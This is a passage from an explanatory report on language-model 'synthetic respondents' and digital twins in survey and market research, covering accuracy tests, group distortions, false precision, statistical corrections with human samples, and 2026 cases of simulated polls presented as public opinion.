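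The average also depends heavily on how many answer options the questions have. Suppose ten toothpaste brands have true shares of 18%, 15%, 13%, 11%, 10%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 5% and 4%. Someone who knows nothing about the market and guesses 10% for each brand will have a mean absolute error of 3.4 points. A buyer needs to see both methods' results on the same questions before comparing 3.3 points with another method's error.

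A model trained on a hundred polls of presidential approval can legitimately use them to forecast the next one, but few clients would pay for a number they could look up. To ensure that the model has not already seen the answers, the tester can finalize the model, prompts and forecasts before the real answers exist, or use unpublished survey results. The tester should also switch off web search so the model can't find published results during the test.

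### Digital twins of real people

Digital twins are built from far more information about each person than Verasight's personas. One public dataset, Twin-2K-500, has more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each. In an early test, twins built from it gave the same answer as their human counterparts on 72% of held-back questions. That was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own earlier answers, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time.

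Olivier Toubia and colleagues then tested digital twins of this kind in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2 on average. The twins' answers could therefore account for about 4% of the differences between people (0.2 squared).

The 72% and 0.2 figures conflict less than they appear to, because a twin that always gives the most common answer will often be right without distinguishing one person from another. Toubia and colleagues also note that the encouraging early evidence came from a narrow set of known experiments and surveys, which might overlap with the models' training data.

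They describe five distortions:

- **Stereotyping:** the twins follow their demographic traits too closely.
- **Insufficient individuation:** the twins differ from one another too little.
- **Representation bias:** the twins imitate some kinds of people better than others.
- **Ideological bias:** the twins' answers lean towards particular political or social views.
- **Hyper-rationality:** the twins are too rational in their judgements and decisions.

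Stereotyping and insufficient individuation are similar to over-determination and variance compression. Hyper-rationality could be a particular problem for consumer research. For example, a twin may choose between two toothpastes by price per ounce, when the person it models would pick the tube with the familiar colours.

A firm that only wants to know how many people will buy can tolerate errors in individual twins if they go in different directions, because they will largely cancel out in the total. But ideological bias and hyper-rationality push many twins the same way, so those errors do not cancel out.

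Gallup is testing whether long interviews make digital twins more accurate. It has a stake in both human and simulated responses, because it sells research based on human answers and partners with Simile, an AI company that makes simulated respondents. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews, which a model now uses to predict how each person would answer other questions. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter call the early results close enough to human answers to justify further work, particularly on questions related to the interview topics. They give no error figures, and Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates.

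Gallup also plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the interviews get older. An interview about someone's finances and health may not help a company much in predicting which toothpaste they like, and a twin made before a competitor launches a product contains no information about it.

### Why some tests exaggerate group differences and others compress them

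Pew published its own comparison in September 2026, using digital twins. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, made some answers look nearly universal, and tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. A firm using such a panel might design separate products for groups that want much the same thing.

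In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, the differences between synthetic groups were too small. Their direction was usually right, with a correlation of 0.79 between the synthetic and real figures. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, the synthetic Democrats and Republicans were also both too close to an even split. The errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the whole population.

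Studies reach conflicting results partly because they ask different questions. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten high-quality US and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, from health and crime to technology use. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. On some questions they erased real differences in people's experiences, such as their access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

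Arithmetic alone would produce some of this pattern. If 90% of a group votes for one party, a model can overstate that share by at most 10 points but can understate it by much more. If two groups barely differ, almost any sizeable error will make them look further apart. Voting divides Americans sharply, so a model has more room to understate the differences between groups in an election than in most attitude surveys.

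The type of question can't be the whole explanation, because Verasight's first test also covered a highly partisan subject and produced exaggerated results. As Futurism reported, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. Between that test and the later ones, Verasight changed the model, the information in the personas and the form of the answers.

The persona data may well have caused the June 2026 result by party. Verasight used separate statistical models to estimate each persona's party, ideology and past vote from demographics and location. If it drew these traits independently, they would be less correlated than they are in real people, just as drawing age and income separately creates too many rich young people. Among personas equally likely to be Democrats or Republicans, and equally likely to have voted for either candidate, independent draws would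 give half of the Democrats a vote for Trump. A model asked to play a Trump-voting Democrat could reasonably give answers near the middle.

This would also explain why Verasight didn't see the same pull towards an even split among Black voters, young people or college graduates, because race, age and education came from real census records. Verasight attributes 3.6 points of its 6.6-point error to the estimated traits and the other 3.0 to the language model. But errors from two sources can reinforce or cancel, so subtraction doesn't show how much each contributed.

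The form of the answers probably matters less than it seems. In its first test, Verasight asked for one answer per persona, which can make a group look unanimous. It asked for probabilities in the later tests. But Chen and colleagues found that when they asked for percentages for each persona, the influence of demographic traits was about as exaggerated as before.

A newer model isn't a sufficient explanation either. Bang and colleagues found that party influenced GPT-6.1-Sol's answers far too much, and that model is from the same generation as the one in the Senate test. But the choice of model does matter, since Ratto's three models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

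The evidence therefore suggests that the questions and the persona data matter more than the form of the answers, and that the choice of model also matters. No single test has varied all of these separately. Verasight could resolve much of this by running GPT-6-sol on one set of questions with both real and estimated party identification, and asking for both single answers and probabilities.

One of Verasight's other results looks like compression but probably isn't. In December 2025 the company compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 Americans across 305 answer options. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, fitted a line that predicts the synthetic share for each option from the real share. Its slope was 0.82, and they concluded that the model avoids extreme percentages. However,

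slope = correlation × (spread of synthetic shares ÷ spread of real shares),

so a slope below 1 can also come from a weak correlation. The average error in this test was 14.5 points, which makes the average squared error at least 14.5², or 210. With a slope of 0.82, the average squared error also equals the variance of the synthetic shares minus 0.64 times the variance of the real ones. The synthetic shares must then have been the more spread out of the two unless the real shares had a standard deviation above 24 points, which is unlikely for questions with about six options each. GPT-5.2 probably gave percentages that were too extreme but often attached them to the wrong answers, which fits Pew's finding that some answers looked nearly universal.

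A firm that finds a 20-point gap between younger and older synthetic shoppers can't assume that the real gap is either smaller or larger. In Ratto's tests, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. The comparison favors the average, because a firm without a survey would not have that figure. But a firm that does have a reliable overall figure could make its segment estimates less accurate by adding simulated differences.

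### From political questions to consumer ones

Politics is probably the easiest subject for synthetic respondents, because many polls and articles cover Americans' political views and a persona's party often predicts its answers. Verasight tested brand awareness and product reactions in its third report, and Morris and Leff describe those results as much worse than the political ones.

Their own test in December 2025 covered 52 single-answer questions, many submitted by people in polling and market research. The personas included demographic traits, party, ideology and 2024 vote. The average error was among the lowest on politics questions, at 12.1 points, and among the highest on health care questions, at 23.4.

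| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 points |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Whether customer service is getting better or worse | 27 |
| Whether workers who know AI are less likely to lose their jobs | 29 |
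| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 |

The theme park is the most informative result for a company. The park was imaginary, so the model's training data could not have included visitor numbers, yet its estimate came within 4 points. Knowing whom someone voted for helps a great deal in guessing whether they would visit Trump Land, but hardly at all in guessing whether they have had poor medical care. Synthetic samples can therefore work well for a consumer question if the personas include something that strongly influences the answer.

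People buy everyday products such as toothpaste because of taste, a dentist's advice, a discount or what their parents bought, and standard demographics are of little use in predicting any of these. StatSocial argues that accuracy depends on the data each synthetic respondent is built from. This is sensible, since a persona with a real purchase history should be more accurate than one with only age and income. Researchers could test this by comparing both kinds of persona with sales or survey results that came after the purchase records and after the model's training.

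Detailed personas can also make simulated answers less accurate. Prolific, a platform researchers use to recruit people for online studies, put political and consumer questions to 996 Americans and then simulated their answers with increasingly detailed personas. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers compared with asking the model for an overall estimate. Prolific benefits when researchers pay for human answers, but Jang and colleagues also found that a single request had a similar advantage on Pew questions. The Prolific researchers recommend simulation for exploration and indicating a direction, but not for measurement.

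Models also handle some consumer survey formats badly. Brand surveys, for example, often ask people to tick every brand on a list that they have bought. On questions like this in the December 2025 test, GPT-5.2 usually picked only one or two options. It never selected 24 of the 77 options, including four that more than 30% of people had chosen. In one case, 40% of people chose an option that none of the about 1,000 synthetic respondents picked. Morris and Leff left these questions out of their main results, and including them would have made the 14.5-point average worse. A toothpaste brand that a third of shoppers buy could go unselected in a synthetic survey.

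Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These may be the groups that companies most need to understand. For example, people on low incomes are likely to care most about the price of a toothpaste, so a firm setting that price would be relying on the least accurate part of its panel.

Synthetic samples are more promising for ranking options than for estimating percentages. The synthetic panels in Maier and colleagues' product tests ranked 57 personal care concepts nearly as well as a second human survey would have, and the responses of Verasight's synthetic voters matched the direction of most group differences. A firm with 20 toothpaste ideas could reasonably use a simulation to decide which five to show to real people, especially if the ideas resemble products that already have thousands of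 reviews. It would have less reason to trust a forecast that 62% of shoppers will buy the top-ranked idea.

A simulation should also do better with some kinds of product than with others. It should do better with denture adhesive than with toothpaste, because a persona's age is a good guide to who might buy denture adhesive, while almost everyone buys toothpaste and chooses it for reasons that aren't in census data.

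## False precision, selective settings and correction with human data

Suppose the toothpaste firm simulates 5,000 shoppers and 62% of the generated answers are "would buy". The usual formula gives a margin of error of at most 1.4 percentage points, so the slide shows "62%, ±1.4", which looks more exact than most opinion polls. But the margin measures only the randomness in the model's answers, not how far they are from the answers real shoppers would give.

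### Why more answers can make the interval worse

For a share *p* and *n* simulated answers, the mean squared error is bias² + *p*(1−*p*)/*n*. Extra answers reduce only the second term. The table uses a share near one half and an illustrative bias of 6.7 points, the size of the error that remained when Verasight simulated 5,000 people.

| Simulated answers | Reported margin | Typical error | Chance that the interval contains the true figure |
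|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 9.7 points | 84% |
| 100 | ±9.8 | 8.4 | 73% |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 7.1 | 15% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 6.7 | almost none |

The estimate improves slightly as the panel grows, but the interval shrinks so much faster that it soon excludes the true value nearly every time.

A random sample of real people has no bias term, so it matches the best the simulation can do when *p*(1−*p*)/*n* equals the squared bias. With a bias of 6.7 points, *n* = 0.25/0.067², or about 56, so no number of simulated shoppers can beat a random sample of about that many real ones. The sample size would be 278 with a bias of 3 points and 17 with a bias of 12 points. Commercial panels aren't random samples and have their own biases, so this comparison somewhat understates the simulation's accuracy relative to theirs.

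### How many real people a simulation is worth

The firm doesn't know its bias on a new product, but it can look at how the simulation did on old questions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use old questions to decide how many answers to generate:

1. Take a set of questions that people have already answered, and simulate answers to each.
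2. For a given sample size, compute an interval from that many simulated answers to each question, and count how often it misses the human average.
3. Increase the sample size until the misses exceed a set limit, and use the largest size that stays within it.

The method keeps the simulated sample small so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the model's bias. After removing a widening factor built into the intervals, the researchers interpret the chosen sample size as the number of people the model effectively represents. GPT-4o did best of the eight models on 385 Pew opinion questions, effectively representing about 58 people. On 412 school maths questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model represented about 20 people or fewer. GPT-5 mini, the newest OpenAI model tested, did worse on the opinion questions than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

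Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested much newer models with a different measure. They divided the average variance of one person's answer by the model's average squared error, which gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. On 961 questions from seven large survey programmes, sixteen models were as accurate as random samples of between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring highest. Some very simple guesses were not far behind. Giving every option an equal share was as accurate as asking 4 respondents, and copying another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as asking 10.

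The models did better on 250 questions from polls taken after their training, where they were worth 7 to 49 respondents, probably because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe. Memorisation may have inflated some of the older results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the widely published General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes.

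The errors behind these averages vary widely between questions. The best model was more accurate than 23 respondents on three quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. The firm cannot tell from the output whether its own question is one with a large error.

Asking several models is not much of a check either, because they tend to make the same errors. If a firm gets 62% from one company's model and 61% from another's, both figures may be wrong in the same direction. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Combined in the best way, the sixteen models were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

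### How the settings change the answer

So far the settings have been fixed, but someone has to choose them. Four models, three prompts, three sets of persona fields, four temperatures and three ways of turning comments into ratings make 432 versions of the toothpaste survey. Most would be easy to defend, and rerunning one costs very little.

Suppose these versions' results scatter around 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 8% of them would reach 62%. An analyst who tries 20 unrelated versions has an 81% chance of getting at least one result that high, and can then report it with its ±1.4. The same is possible with human surveys, but 20 rounds of fieldwork would cost 20 times as much as one. Even an honest analyst may do this, because it is natural to keep adjusting a prompt until the result looks right.

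*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. The draft's abstract counts 18 models, though its tables list about 30. The models answered 30 policy questions in the role of participants in a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The median error ranged from 6.5 points for the best models to 22.8 for the worst. The best model also depended on the measure. Google's Gemma 2 27B had one of the lowest median errors, but it got the majority opinion wrong on 8 of the 30 questions and was off by 48 points on one of them. GPT-5 mini had a median error of 9.7 points but got the majority wrong on only 3 questions, so a vendor could advertise either model as the more accurate.

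The order of a persona's details can also matter. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo descriptions of the same 200 people 100 times, shuffling only the order of their traits in the prompt. Here are the results for four of the questions.

| Policy | Lowest support | Highest support |
|---|---|---|
| More border patrols | 32% | 38% |
| Joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade deal | 44% | 58% |
| Cutting police spending | 36% | 52% |
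| Abortion only after rape or incest, or to save the mother's life | 21% | 41% |

Two of these policies have majority support in some orders and not in others. The draft gives no results for 100 runs in a fixed order, so part of the spread may be the model's ordinary randomness. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model. Still, someone looking for a convenient number can exploit the variation whether it comes from the order or from chance.

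*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* used 252 combinations of settings to simulate the answers of 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people. Among the simulated ones, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link in either direction. With 85 people, chance alone would give the correlation a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

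The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. A researcher could not have known in advance from the settings which one was right.

The study also reran part of Argyle and colleagues' early work, in which GPT-3 had reproduced the pattern of associations among Americans' traits and political views with a correlation of 0.72. Of 66 alternative combinations of settings, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The highest came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full personas, a setup that had ranked in the bottom third in the first experiment. A firm therefore can't rely on another study to identify the best settings for its own.

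The scoring method is another choice, and in Maier and colleagues' product tests it changed how closely the same comments matched people's ratings.

### Fixing the settings in advance and reporting every run

Psychologists addressed the same problem in human studies with preregistration, writing down the plan before seeing any results. For a simulated survey, the plan would have to name the exact model version, the full prompt, the persona fields and their order, the temperature, the scoring method and the number of runs. It should also state how refusals and unusable answers will be handled. In the rerun of Argyle and colleagues' work, the number of simulated people with complete answers ranged from 0 to all 500, so leaving out the failures can change the sample considerably.

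A plan can't guarantee that the model stays the same, as the shift in ChatGPT's answers in 2023 showed. Saving the raw outputs with their dates at least lets others check the calculation.

*The threat of analytic flexibility* also recommends a specification curve, a chart of the results, ordered by size, from every reasonable combination of settings. The toothpaste firm might then report that its planned run gave 62% and that 60 alternatives ranged from 43% to 68%. A client would learn much more from that than from ±1.4. The range still isn't a margin of error, because all 61 runs could be too high.

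If the firm has some human answers, it can use half to choose the settings and the other half to test them, but this needs a fairly large sample. With the 85 people, the best settings for one half matched that half's correlation to within 0.003. In the other half, the same settings gave a correlation of −0.02 when the true figure was 0.36. This worked much better with the 500 participants in the second experiment, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

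### Correcting the result with a paired sample

Chapman (2026), in *Synthetic Survey Data?*, asks why a firm that has to collect human answers to show that its simulation works shouldn't just use those answers. The best reply comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small human sample to correct a large set of predictions.

The firm asks 200 real shoppers about the toothpaste and also simulates each of them. Among the real shoppers, 48% would buy. Their digital twins put the figure at 60%, so the simulation is 12 points too high for these people. The firm then applies the same correction to its 5,000 simulated shoppers:

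corrected share = 62% + (48% − 60%) = 50%.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain why this works even with a badly biased model. The bias appears in the 5,000 and again, with the opposite sign, in the correction, so it cancels out on average and the estimate centers on the real shoppers' answer.

It also has an honest margin of error, but a disappointing one. The variance of the corrected share is

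Var(simulated answer)/5,000 + Var(real answer − twin's answer)/200.

The second term is much larger. Earlier tests of digital twins found a correlation of about 0.2 between the twins' answers and the real ones. At that correlation, the difference between the real answer and the twin's has a variance of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the real answer alone. The standard error is about 4.5 points. The 200 real shoppers alone would have given 48% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the firm would have done better to ignore the simulation.

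Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by letting the data decide how much to rely on the predictions. Their version multiplies the simulated part by a number λ:

corrected share = 48% + λ × (62% − 60%).

When λ is 1, this is the plain method, and when λ is 0, it is the human survey alone. In the example the best value is about 0.2, which gives 48.4%. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives a formula for the gain:

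tuned variance ÷ human-only variance = 1 − (1 − share of cases with human answers) × correlation².

Here that is 1 − (5,000/5,200) × 0.2², or 0.96. The 5,000 simulated shoppers cut the variance by about 4%, as much as eight more interviews would. The gain rises steeply with better twins.

| Correlation between person and twin | Standard error, plain method | Standard error, tuned method | Interviews the tuned result is worth |
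|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 378 |

Results from real surveys fall in the lower part of that range. Wei and Zhu applied the plain method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, using a census file of over three million people as the large sample. The best language model results were equivalent to adding 2.6% more respondents on the health questions and 2.8% more on the opinion questions. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier survey answers were equivalent to adding about 7% to 12% more.

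A language model has an advantage with a new product because there are no earlier answers to train a statistical model on. GPT-5 mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. However, self-rated health follows age and income fairly closely. Taste in toothpaste probably doesn't, so a language model may predict it less well.

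The correction works only if the 200 shoppers represent the market, because it can't repair a biased human sample. The firm must also build the 200 twins and the 5,000 personas in the same way, and both groups must come from the same population. In the example, the 5,000 personas scored 2 points higher than the twins. Adding some of those 2 points is right if the 200 shoppers happened to include slightly fewer keen buyers than the market does, but it adds an error if the firm's invented personas include too many rich young people. Correcting the result for one segment also requires enough real people in it, and 15 shoppers over 65 would not be enough.

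The correction also leaves less room for choosing a convenient result. Different prompts might put the uncorrected figure anywhere from 43% to 68%, but a prompt that raises the 5,000 answers by 10 points should raise the 200 twins' answers by about as much, so the increase cancels out.

### Other ways to use a few real answers

Pairing people with twins isn't always practical. Bang and colleagues describe a simpler method, which counts the simulation as a small number of extra respondents. If earlier surveys suggest that it is worth 23 people, the firm combines its results as

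(200 × 48% + 23 × 62%) ÷ 223 = 49.4%.

On average over many questions, this method is as accurate as asking 223 people, compared with 208 for the tuned correction. But it leaves some of the simulation's bias in the answer, so it can do worse than the human sample alone on a question where the model is badly wrong. Any weight up to twice the right one still helps on average.

Researchers can also put real answers in the prompt. On weekly US poll questions, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as informative as answers from 31 respondents when the prompt included no real results, 39 when it included results for three other questions from the same survey, and 51 when it included half of the survey. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped.

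The largest gain was for subgroups. When the model was asked directly how a group such as young voters had answered, its estimate was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of that group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, the estimate was as accurate as a survey of 163 members. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as surveying 15. This is more encouraging than Ratto's finding that models' group estimates were less accurate than simply using the overall average, perhaps because the new test corrected the overall level first. Most of the polls were about politics, though, and the groups included party supporters, whose differences are large and well known. Differences between older and younger toothpaste buyers might be much harder to guess.

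Asking people every question still worked better than leaving some questions to simulation alone. With a budget averaging 50 interviews per question, asking each question of 50 people and adding the simulation was equivalent to having 81 respondents, compared with 72 when half the questions went to 100 people and the rest were simulated.

### What old questions can promise about a new one

A firm may want to use a simulation because it has no human answers about the new product. It can still calibrate the new result by adjusting it for the simulation's errors on old questions. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, work out what this can guarantee.

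Suppose the firm has tested 39 earlier toothpastes on both real and simulated shoppers. For each one, it subtracts the simulated share from the real share. The gaps run from −20 to +2 points and average −10. The new toothpaste scores 62% in the simulation, so the best estimate is 52%. The simplest version of the method adds the lowest and highest gaps to 62%, giving a 95% interval of 42% to 64% for what a human survey would find.

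This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works. If the new toothpaste comes from the same stream of products as the 39 old ones, its gap is equally likely to fall in any position among the 40. It has a 1 in 40 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, which leaves a 95% chance that it falls between the lowest and highest old gaps. With fewer than 39 old products, this version can't give a 95% interval.

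An interval 22 points wide is much less precise than ±1.4, and about 80 interviews with randomly chosen shoppers would give the same width. Generating more simulated answers won't narrow the interval much, because most of the width comes from how unpredictable the model's errors have been.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the old and new products could swap places without changing the odds. A mint toothpaste that follows 39 other mint toothpastes might qualify. A chewable tablet probably wouldn't, nor would a product the firm chose to simulate because it was unusual. Changing the model or prompt after measuring the old gaps also breaks exchangeability, unless the firm reruns the old products with the new settings. Tan and Zrnic show that coverage falls gradually as the old and new cases become less alike, and they let the analyst give similar cases more weight. But the size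 of the drop depends on how much the cases differ, which nobody can measure without human answers to the new question.

They tried the method on ratings of political and social groups in the American National Election Studies, using 33 comparisons from the previous wave. Intervals calculated as if the simulated answers were real were too narrow and often missed the human averages. The calibrated intervals were wider and contained the human averages about 85% of the time, as intended. Repeated questions about familiar groups are a favourable case for the method because the old and new tasks are nearly the same.

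Chapman doubts that calibration can work in general. Nobody can draw a sample from all possible surveys, so in his view a good match in one study is no evidence of a good match in the next. That is a strong objection to a vendor that validates its panel on election polls and then sells it for testing toothpaste. It is less convincing against a firm that tests 40 similar products a year, because that firm has a sample of the problems it faces.

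Even that firm has to choose its old questions carefully, because leakage would make the old gaps too small and the new interval too narrow. Its own unpublished surveys are safer. The guarantee is also only that about 95% of the intervals across the whole series of products should contain the human result, so any one of them could miss it. If the launch of one toothpaste could ruin the firm, it needs to ask real shoppers about that toothpaste.

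## Simulated and invented polls reported as public opinion

When a model simulates survey answers, people who see the figures only in a press release, a slide or a news story may mistake them for results from a real survey. This happened in the United States in 2026 with a simulation about maternal health. In the same year, two supposed polling firms published figures they had made up.

### The maternal health "poll"

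In March 2026, Heartland Forward, a non-profit policy group in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the country's maternal death rate within five years. To measure public support, it commissioned figures from Aaru, a start-up that builds populations of AI agents, each of which plays one person. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) included these results:

- 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem.
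- 43.6% understand that the US has a higher maternal death rate than similar countries.
- 78.8% support more federal funding to reduce it, and 79.2% support paid maternity leave from employers.
- 52.6% trust physicians on the subject, and 52.1% trust nurses.
- Nearly 60% of respondents report that they or someone close to them had complications during pregnancy or childbirth.

No humans answered these questions, as the poll-averaging website FiftyPlusOne (50+1) pointed out in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). G. Elliott Morris, who writes for the site, also tested synthetic polls for Verasight.

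The result about complications is the strangest of the five. An agent can forecast what people would say about federal funding, but it has no pregnancies or relatives of its own to report on. The 60% is at best an estimate of how common complications are, worded as if people had described their own lives. Heartland Forward also reported 67.7% for rural respondents and concluded that the crisis affected rural communities more directly. Someone deciding where to open a clinic might mistake that for evidence from patients.

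Heartland Forward wrote that majorities trusted physicians and nurses, but an error of 3 points would be enough to turn either majority into a minority. Verasight's most elaborate synthetic poll was off by an average of 6.6 points.

At the end of the document, Heartland Forward explained that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioural data. It called Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and said that the approach, unlike traditional polling, was not subject to bias, tired respondents or interviewer effects. Simulated respondents don't get tired or react to an interviewer, but they can be biased. The document gave no sample size, question wording or test of accuracy.

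### How the word "simulated" disappeared

The Heartland Forward (2026) press release opened with the statement that Americans were united on maternal health. It then referred to "new national research" and "the poll". Only a closing note mentioned a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Even a reporter who read the note could have thought that Aaru had surveyed real adults.

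Axios, an American news site, published an interview with the campaign's founder the same day. The story, *Olivia Walton* (Axios, 2026), reported Aaru's finding that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, at first without mentioning that the people were simulated. Axios later described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change, but the sentence still says that "a majority of people" trust their doctors. It also refers to people's own doctors, while Heartland Forward's results list only "physicians". Those could be quite different questions, and a reader can't tell which one the agents answered without seeing the question wording.

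On 31 March, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (Axios, 2026) repeated the 88% figure. This time it credited the figure to Heartland Forward and didn't name Aaru, so readers had no indication that it needed checking.

| Document | Description of the source | Mention of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Results document | "Poll", "respondents" | In the closing note |
| Press release | "New national research", "poll" | In the closing note |
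| Axios, 19 March, first version | Findings by Aaru | None |
| Axios, 19 March, updated | Findings by "an AI simulation research firm" | Beside the finding |
| Axios, 31 March | Heartland Forward research | None |

Neither Axios headline used the figures, but a headline would have had even less room for the word "simulated".

In a *New York Times* essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht called the findings "made up". That is too strong if it suggests that somebody chose the numbers, because they came from a simulation run by Aaru. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation in both of its documents, but it did so in a note at the end and called the agents "respondents" and "Americans" everywhere else. Anyone who copied a single figure was therefore likely to omit the disclosure. Writing "88% of simulated Americans" would have made the figure much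 harder to misquote.

The same campaign later commissioned a survey of real people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that KAConsulting surveyed 1,001 registered voters in July, and that 77% said maternal health in America needed to improve. The question was different, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the 88%. Repeating some of the March questions would have tested the simulation.

### A sample of 373 people and 114 agents

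Also in March, the Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling firm, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, according to Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the election forecaster Nate Silver. The agents made up 23% of the combined sample of 487.

If every answer counts equally, the combined share is

(373 × people's share + 114 × agents' share) ÷ 487.

Suppose 50% of the people and 70% of the agents support a candidate. The poll would show 54.7%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't separate the people's answers from the agents'. The usual formula would also give a margin of error of 4.4 points instead of 5.1, although the firm had not interviewed any more people.

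A few simulated answers can improve a small survey, but the 114 mixed with answers from the institute's 373 real respondents are probably too many. In tests by Bang and colleagues, even the best model was worth fewer than 50 randomly chosen respondents on average. Giving simulated answers more than twice the right weight makes a survey less accurate than leaving them out. The comparison is rough because the 373 people were not a random sample. Silver Bulletin reports that even Ben Warner, co-founder of the synthetic-sampling company Electric Twin, did not find the mixture particularly defensible.

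The institute got into more serious trouble in August over answers from human respondents. It admitted that in a poll on Florida's primary for governor, it had counted some respondents who chose Jay Collins as leaning towards James Fishback. Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June. FiftyPlusOne banned the institute permanently and removed all its polls.

### Are they polls or forecasts?

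FiftyPlusOne had already announced in March that it would not include synthetic polls in its averages, for two main reasons. First, a simulation only predicts what people would say, while a poll asks them. Second, an average of several polls is usually more accurate than one poll because different pollsters make partly different mistakes, but simulations often draw on the same sources and are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Some of those sources are polls, so an average that included simulations could count old polls again as new evidence.

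The rule also excludes polls that mix people and agents, and FiftyPlusOne doesn't lose much by leaving them out. Prediction-powered inference can combine the two soundly, but an aggregator would have to check that each pollster had used it correctly, and the gain from language models has been small so far.

Silver Bulletin similarly likes models but doesn't count them as polls. It also excludes estimates for individual states or districts that come from a statistical model of a larger survey. Silver added that cheaper modelling makes original data more valuable. A model might reasonably estimate from past patterns how young Black men who voted for Trump would answer, but a campaign would have to reach them to find out that they had changed their minds.

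Companies that sell simulations make different claims for them. Warner compares a poll to a hammer and a simulation to a saw, and told Silver Bulletin that he would probably not expect other data to beat asking people how they will vote. He thinks his system would be useful for modelling turnout, and argues that academics' failures with simple methods don't show that a well-funded company will fail. Aaru's founders have made much bolder claims. Cameron Fink said in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, and Ned Koh has claimed that Aaru can predict customers' behaviour more accurately than a company that talks to them directly.

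Aaru describes its method more carefully in *How a simulation works*. The company says it estimates how responses change across a population under stated conditions, and that the result is "a distribution of possible behavior". It prefers to check its results against what people do, and treats surveys as an additional test. It also lists bias, gaps in coverage and irregular updates among the model's limits, which contradicts the note in Heartland Forward's document. By this description, Aaru's product is a conditional forecast, and the aggregators are right to keep it out of polling averages.

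A vendor could reply that ordinary polls now rely heavily on modelling too. Morris (2026) acknowledges that response rates have collapsed, that Pew weights its panel by a dozen variables, and that the New York Times/Siena poll now relies more on modelling in its weighting. Two pollsters could weight the same interviews differently and publish different results.

But weighting only changes how much each person's answer counts. If a policy loses 10 points of support after a scandal, some poll respondents will give different answers, and the weighted result will fall too. A simulation will show the change only if its data already contain signs of it or the model correctly predicts how people will react. Aaru gives its agents current news, but adding news to the prompts mostly made Verasight's results worse. Gallup, which is testing simulated responses, acknowledges that the technology could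 erode public trust.

### Median Strategies and the mayor's post

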